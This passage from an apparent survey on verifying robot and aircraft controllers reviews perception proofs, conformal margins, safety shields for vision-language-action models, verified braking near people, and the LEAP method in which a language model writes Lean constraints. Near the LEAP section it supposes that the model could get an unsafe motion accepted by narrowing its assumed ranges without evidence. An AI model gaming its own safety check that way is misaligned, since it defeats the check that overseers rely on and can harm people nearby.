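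The grey result covers less variation than it seems to, because its four latent variables range over only ±0.01, compared with ±0.8 for TaxiNet. The GAN may therefore generate almost the same image each time for a given distance.

The choice of perception network also affects how much computing time verification takes. In ten GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network and 10 with a much larger attention-based one. The larger network's distance estimates had an average error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the smaller network. The colour results in the table use the convolutional network.

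### From generated images to real ones

Katz and colleagues measure how well their generator covers the training images. For each image, they use a verifier to search over all values of the latent variables for the closest image the generator can produce at the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black. They rejected one generator after this test showed that it had learned to draw only the gaps between the centre-line dashes.

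The test covers only 10,000 images, so it doesn't bound the distance for every image the camera might record. Even a small distance in pixels can affect the controller. If TaxiNet's estimate can shift by 2 metres per unit of distance, an image 0.5 away from the nearest generated one could shift the estimate by a metre. An engineer could include this error in the proof, but only with a distance limit that holds for all real images.

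Akinwande and colleagues test their models on images held back from training. On TaxiNet, which they modelled but did not verify again, the world model's typical pixel error was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.041 for the GAN. On the colour braking scene it was 0.118, compared with 0.191. Multiplying the world model's errors by the square root of the number of pixel values converts them to the distance used for TaxiNet, which gives about 0.36 for a typical runway image and 6.5 for a typical road image. The proof therefore does not cover the road images, even though they come from the same simulator as the training data.

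The comparison with the GAN on the road also favours the world model, which received each image's true sun altitude while the GAN's latent variables stayed at their central values. The GAN's training images are unpublished and may show different scenes. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera. They also do not claim that their proofs account for rounding errors in the bounding software.

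Of these closed-loop studies, only the original version of the deterministic study turns its result into a probabilistic guarantee about the system with its original camera. Geng and colleagues ran pairs of trajectories from the same random starts, one with the camera's images and one with the world model's. They recorded the largest difference in each pair, used conformal prediction to set a margin that should cover 95% of new starts, and widened the final reachable set by this margin.

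| System | Margin | Successful cells proved without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Car on a hill | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

A cell counts as successful if all 100 simulated starts from it reached the goal. For the pole, the goal is an angle within 12 degrees of upright, and a margin of 0.093 radians takes up 5.3 of those degrees. The GAN's margin of 1.472 radians would have exceeded all 12.

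The 95% applies to a start drawn at random from the whole starting set, not to each cell. If all starts are equally likely, every start in 180 of the pole's 3,600 cells could fail, so a robot that always started in one of those cells would have no protection. The "real" camera images in these tests are also rendered by a simulator. The 2026 revision omits the conformal margin, so its certificates are proofs about the world model alone, and transfer to the real system is left to future work.

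Landing systems under development are more complex than any of these loops. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a set of runway images, describes systems that detect the runway, use it to calculate the aircraft's position and then guide the descent. Formal verification of such systems has covered the network that finds key points on the runway. Most work in this area relies on private data or a single simulator.

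A system can also check the estimates in flight. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combines calibrated uncertainty estimates with a consistency check borrowed from satellite navigation. The four corners of a runway, for example, give eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If the network badly misplaces one corner, usually no camera position and orientation will fit all eight coordinates. The check works on the actual image and needs no model of what the camera might see, but it cannot prove before the approach that the landing will be safe.

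## Robots run by large models: verifying a small module or checking each action

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the can in the other bin", and outputs a robot's movements. VLAs are far larger than the controllers in the earlier cases. SmolVLA, a compact VLA used in one of the experiments below, has about 256 million parameters, while the aircraft networks had 300 hidden units each and the hovering quadrotor's controller had 16.

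Depth, as well as the number of parameters, makes large networks hard to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, computed guaranteed bounds for a network with about a billion weights, using 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor. But the network had only one hidden layer, so the method had to approximate only one layer of nonlinear functions. In a deep network, looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next. To save memory, they also tried splitting networks between two processors and bounding some inner layers with plain ranges. This changed the final bounds by up to 6 for a network with four layers and by up to 792 for one with six.

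It is also hard to specify what a verifier should prove about a VLA. Whether a movement is safe depends on the objects in the picture, and no formula picks out every image that shows a glass near the edge of a table. The methods in this section therefore leave the large model unverified. Their guarantees come from verifying a small network that makes the final choice of action, or from checking each movement before the robot carries it out.

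### A small network between the large model and the motors

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* presents FEARL, a design that splits the controller in two. The large model condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers, z. A small network with two hidden layers of 32 units takes z and the readings s of a simple safety sensor, and it alone selects the action.

For a wheeled robot indoors, s is a set of 11 lidar distances spread across the front half-circle, and the actions are "turn left", "turn right" and "forward". Each safety property has the form

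if s is in R, the action is not in the forbidden set, for every z with entries between −1 and 1

One property is that the robot must not drive forward when all three middle rays measure 20 centimetres or less. The large model's output passes through a function that keeps every entry of z between −1 and 1, so the set of possible messages is known in advance. The property covers every possible message, so it holds even if the large model misreads the instruction or hallucinates an object.

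The verifier, ε-ProVe, divides the small network's inputs into boxes and tests 3,500 random points in each. The resulting certificate is statistical but very reliable. If 0.5% of a box were unsafe, the chance that all the points would miss the unsafe part would be 0.995^3500, or about 2 in 100 million.

During operation, actions from certified boxes go straight to the motors. Elsewhere, a shield checks each proposed action against the properties and replaces any that breaks one. The table gives the simulation results, where a violation is a run that broke a safety rule.

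| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% |

Verification took less than an hour for each. With SmolVLA, the shield replaced only 1.13% of actions, or about one in 90, but success fell by 12 points. A run can last 500 steps, so replacements at this rate can affect most runs.

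On a physical robot, the shielded controller had no collisions in 18 runs, while the same controller without the shield collided in 5 of 18. Each reached the goal in 11 runs. By the formula for failure-free trials, 18 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%.

The certified shares are less informative than they look. All five indoor properties apply only when two or three neighbouring rays read 20 centimetres or less, which is true in under 1% of the lidar's input space by volume. If the published shares refer to the whole input space, as the paper describes them, the 0.5% tolerance could cover about 40% of the inputs to which the properties apply. For rules this simple, the shield could check every action directly, with very little computation and no tolerance. The certificate would be more useful for constraints that take longer to check.

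The paper also bounds how much the shield can reduce the reward. The bound multiplies the uncertified share by the number of steps. For the indoor robot with the custom model, it is at least 0.211 × 500, or about 105 times the maximum reward, which is too loose to be useful.

As with the aircraft networks, the verified properties concern single actions, and whether they prevent collisions depends on how the robot moves. The simulated robot advances about 6 centimetres per action, so a 20-centimetre rule probably leaves it enough room. But the rule can miss thin obstacles. At 20 centimetres, neighbouring rays are about 6 centimetres apart, so a chair leg 4 centimetres wide blocks at most one, and no property applies. On the physical robot, a ray that returns no reading counts as 3 metres of free space, so a surface the lidar fails to detect is treated as open floor.

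### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

An older kind of safeguard, developed for arms working beside people, checks the robot's motion and needs no access to the controller's network. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) uses it to ensure that an arm stops completely before a person can touch it.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a safeguard that checks each step of a robot arm's motion before the arm takes it. In each control cycle, the safeguard takes one step of the controller's planned motion and adds a full braking manoeuvre to the end. It then computes all the space the arm could occupy during this combined motion and all the space a nearby person could reach in the same time. If the two never overlap, the arm takes the step.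 If they do, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in the previous cycle.

The guarantee has no time limit because the arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and never takes a step without a verified way to stop afterwards. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this argument to other kinds of robot.

The proof relies on knowing where the person is, to within a stated error and delay, and how fast people move. Designers commonly assume that no part of the body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. If the step and the braking together take a tenth of a second, the person's reachable space grows by 16 centimetres in every direction. An arm with this safeguard can keep working with a person about 20 centimetres away, but it can't hand anything over.

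Thumm and colleagues therefore allow contact if the arm is slow enough. Their rule for each part of the arm and of the body is

no overlap, or kinetic energy ≤ the injury limit for that contact

The limit depends on whether the arm could clamp the person against something. Safe contact forces can be up to 20 times higher when the person is free to move away, so the safeguard lets the arm move faster where reachable sets rule out clamping. A single speed limit for all robots is a poor substitute because energy also depends on mass. The industrial standard treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe in its reduced-speed mode, but heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed.

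### Correcting a movement without stopping

A safeguard can also use a barrier function to find the nearest safe movement instead of stopping the arm. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and keeps them away from another ellipsoid around the hazard. The calculation takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with 177 for each call to the VLA. In tests on a small physical robot, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The filter protects only what the ellipsoids cover, and only if the camera locates the hazard correctly. *VLPSA* (2026) extends barrier filtering to the whole arm and any object it holds, and gives conditions that guarantee avoidance.

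The check can also be a trained network. *Pre-VLA* (2026) estimates whether each short sequence of movements is safe and useful before the robot carries it out. This check raised average success on a set of simulated tasks from 30.8% to 37.6%, but it gives no guarantee because nobody has proved anything about the checking network.

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, work in joint space, where a single point gives the angles of all the arm's joints. The set of collision-free points has no convenient formula, even when the obstacles are simple boxes, but a simulator can quickly check whether any given point is a collision. X-Safe uses these checks to build a small safe region around the arm's present position:

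1. Start with a box containing every position the arm could reach in one step, which for one of the test arms means a change of up to 0.015 radians per joint.
2. Draw 1,024 random points in the region, add a few around the proposed movement, and check each for collisions.
3. If few enough of them collide to pass a statistical test, accept the region.
4. Otherwise, search along the line from each colliding point to the present position for a free point, and cut the region there with a flat boundary at right angles to the line. Then return to step 2, up to 12 times in all.

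The safeguard then shortens the proposed movement a:

a_safe = (distance to the region's edge / distance to the box's edge) × a

with both distances measured in the direction of a. Suppose the region ends at 0.012 in that direction and the box at 0.015. A proposed movement of 0.005 becomes 0.004, although 0.005 was already inside the region. The arm therefore slows down as it approaches an obstacle, and X-Safe altered 54% of all movements in simulation. If no region passes the test in time, the arm moves towards the centre of the best region found so far, away from the obstacles.

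### What the X-Safe guarantee covers

The guarantee for each accepted region is

P(more than ε of the region's volume is in collision) ≤ δ

with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.005. For a sequence of n movements, the probability that any region fails is at most nδ. The theorem requires at least 2 ln(1/δ)/(ετ²) samples, where τ is a setting of the test, equal to 0.5 here. That comes to about 2,120, while the experiments used 1,024. By the same formula, 1,024 samples support a confidence of about 92% per region, not 99.5%.

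If 2% of a region's volume is in collision, the arm has a 2% chance of colliding only if it moves to a random point in that region. Beaudin and colleagues make this assumption, but an arm reaching for a can between two boxes keeps heading for the parts near the obstacles. The extra samples around the proposed movement help, though the theorem does not account for them. Even if the chance of collision were truly limited to 2% per step, that would allow about 21 colliding steps in an average run of 1,057 steps, so the evidence that X-Safe avoids collisions comes mainly from the tests.

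The main test consisted of 200 runs in which a simulated arm had to pick up a can from a cluttered bin and drop it in another bin.

| Safeguard | Success | Time steps in collision | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 |
| X-Safe, but stopping when no region passes | 44% | Not reported | Not reported |

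X-Safe needed its fallback in only 4% of time steps, but replacing the fallback with a stop cut success by a third (last row), because the arm got stuck beside obstacles. RAIL, a different kind of safeguard, corrects movements using reachable sets for a simplified model of the arm. *RAIL* (2024) reports no collisions in its own tests, so the 0.8% here may reflect a difference in set-up.

The collision rate for X-Safe is 0.04% in the published table and 0.02% in the text. At 0.04%, the average run has about 0.4 colliding steps, which is very low compared with the unprotected arm.

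On a physical arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the unprotected controller hit something in all 25 runs and still succeeded in 13. With X-Safe it hit nothing and succeeded in 11, but successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. Most of the failures came from a loop in which the controller pushed towards the obstacle and the fallback moved the arm away. The method assumes that the obstacles stay still and that the simulator's copy of the scene is accurate, so it does not yet replace a verified stop near people.

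### Writing the constraints in Lean

These safeguards all check for collisions or limit contact forces. A robot can also fail by dropping a cup or spilling its contents, and the rules against that differ from task to task. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write these rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs.

The language model never outputs a movement. It writes a list of constraints for the task, drawing on a library of physical laws. Some constraints describe the goal, others the physics of the grasp, and others the limits of the arm. A separate program searches for a motion q that satisfies

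gᵢ(q′, θ) ≥ 0 for every constraint i, every scene θ and every motion q′ close to q

Here θ covers everything the robot has not measured exactly, such as the weight of a cup, and q′ allows for small errors in following the commands. The check uses interval arithmetic on whole numbers, so it has no rounding error.

Friction gives a simple example. Two gripper pads, each pressing with force N, can hold a cup of mass m if

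2μN − mg ≥ 0

Suppose the friction coefficient μ is 0.5 and the cup weighs between 0.32 and 0.40 kg. With N = 3.5 newtons, the left side ranges from 0.36 for the lightest cup down to −0.42 for the heaviest, so LEAP does not certify the grasp. With N = 4 newtons, the left side is at least 0.08, so LEAP certifies the grasp. If the cup might be full of water, only the mass range changes. In one demonstration, doubling the mass ruled out grasps by the rim and the handle and left only a grasp from the side.

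When the ranges are too wide to certify any motion, LEAP can instead estimate the chance of success by sampling possible scenes. The user decides in advance whether the robot may act on such an estimate.

In the main real-robot test, an arm had to put a ball into a bowl and then the bowl onto a plate. The baseline was GPT-6 Astra, a large general-purpose model, which chose the gripper's next position directly from the sensor data.

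| Ball | LEAP | GPT-6 Astra acting directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Baseball | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Golf ball | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A difference as large as 13 against 5 successes out of 15 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The choice of language model could explain part of it, because LEAP normally uses Claude Opus 5.5 to write the constraints. In 200 simulated tasks where both approaches used that model, it succeeded in 48% when acting directly, 61.5% with LEAP and a single attempt, and 95% when LEAP could plan once more after a failure.

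Fan and colleagues also recorded 30 motions, half of them successful, with a person controlling the arm, and asked both systems to predict the outcomes. LEAP predicted all 30 correctly, while GPT-6 Astra got only 2 right. Guessing would get about 15 right, so a score of 2 suggests a systematic error in how the model judged the motions. This makes the comparison hard to interpret.

### What a LEAP certificate leaves out

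All these figures measure task success, not safety, and they show that a motion can pass the check and still fail. According to Fan and colleagues, a certificate does not show that the true scene lies within the assumed ranges, that the arm follows its commands closely enough, that the constraints hold between the checked points on the path, or that contact obeys the chosen laws. For example, if the cup actually weighs 0.5 kg, the certified grip of 4 newtons will drop it.

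The certificate also covers only the constraints that the language model wrote, since the software adds none. If the model omits a constraint for a vase behind the bowl, a motion that knocks the vase over can pass. When no motion passes, the model may revise its assumed ranges and physical constraints, but not the goal. This is sensible when a new measurement justifies the change, but a model could also get a bad motion accepted by narrowing a range without good evidence. A fixed list of collision constraints that the model cannot edit would prevent some of these failures.

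### Safe now, stuck later

A movement can pass any of these checks and still lead somewhere from which the robot can't finish safely. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call this a safe dead end. They propose ranking the possible next actions by what the VLA is likely to do afterwards. In the simplest version, the score of an action a is

π(a) × P(the robot finishes the task safely after a)

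where π(a) is the probability that the VLA gives to a. Suppose the VLA gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chances of finishing safely after them are 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The scores are 0, 0.15 and 0.09, so the robot should take the second action. A check on immediate safety might accept all three, and the VLA would favour the first.

The second factor depends on the VLA's own later behaviour. A value of zero means that this VLA will not finish safely, though another controller might. Computing the factor exactly would require simulating many possible futures at every step, so the practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough score based on the robot's recent history. It intervenes only when there is a warning sign, such as the VLA repeating a movement that has just failed, so it misses dead ends that give no such warning.

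In six simulated settings, VICS-G reduced a measure of unsafe events by 1.9% to 57.5%, while its success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original. A method that considered only immediate safety reduced unsafe events by 36% to 88%, but its success rate was 3.5 to 20.3 points below the original, and its runs were shorter. Simulating a few possible futures once per run raised the number of successful runs with no unsafe events from 48 to 52 out of 172. These results do not guarantee safety, and Nguyen and colleagues have not tested VICS-G on a physical robot.

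The verified stop gives the strongest safety guarantee, because the arm never enters a state from which it cannot stop safely. It doesn't ensure that the arm completes its task, and an arm that has stopped beside an obstacle may never finish. X-Safe assumes that a slow arm among stationary objects can nearly always stay where it is, and its fallback moves the arm back into open space. This frees many arms that would otherwise be stuck, but it can also cause the endless loop seen on the physical robot.

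FEARL's properties don't address the problem, and the indoor ones can also leave the robot with no permitted action. An obstacle within 20 centimetres on the left rules out turning left or driving forward, and an obstacle within the same distance on the right rules out turning right or driving forward. In a narrow gap, the properties therefore forbid all three actions, and the shield has nothing safe to substitute. The outdoor robot avoids this because its properties always allow turning. Adding "stop" to the indoor robot's actions would give the shield a safe option, though the robot might then stay in the gap.

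LEAP checks that a motion achieves the goal of the current step, but not that the next step will still be possible. For example, a ball could land in the bowl where it blocks the only good place to grip the rim. Replanning after each motion helps only if some valid motion remains. The language model could add constraints for later steps, but it would have to predict what those steps need. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of physical contact among the field's persistent gaps.
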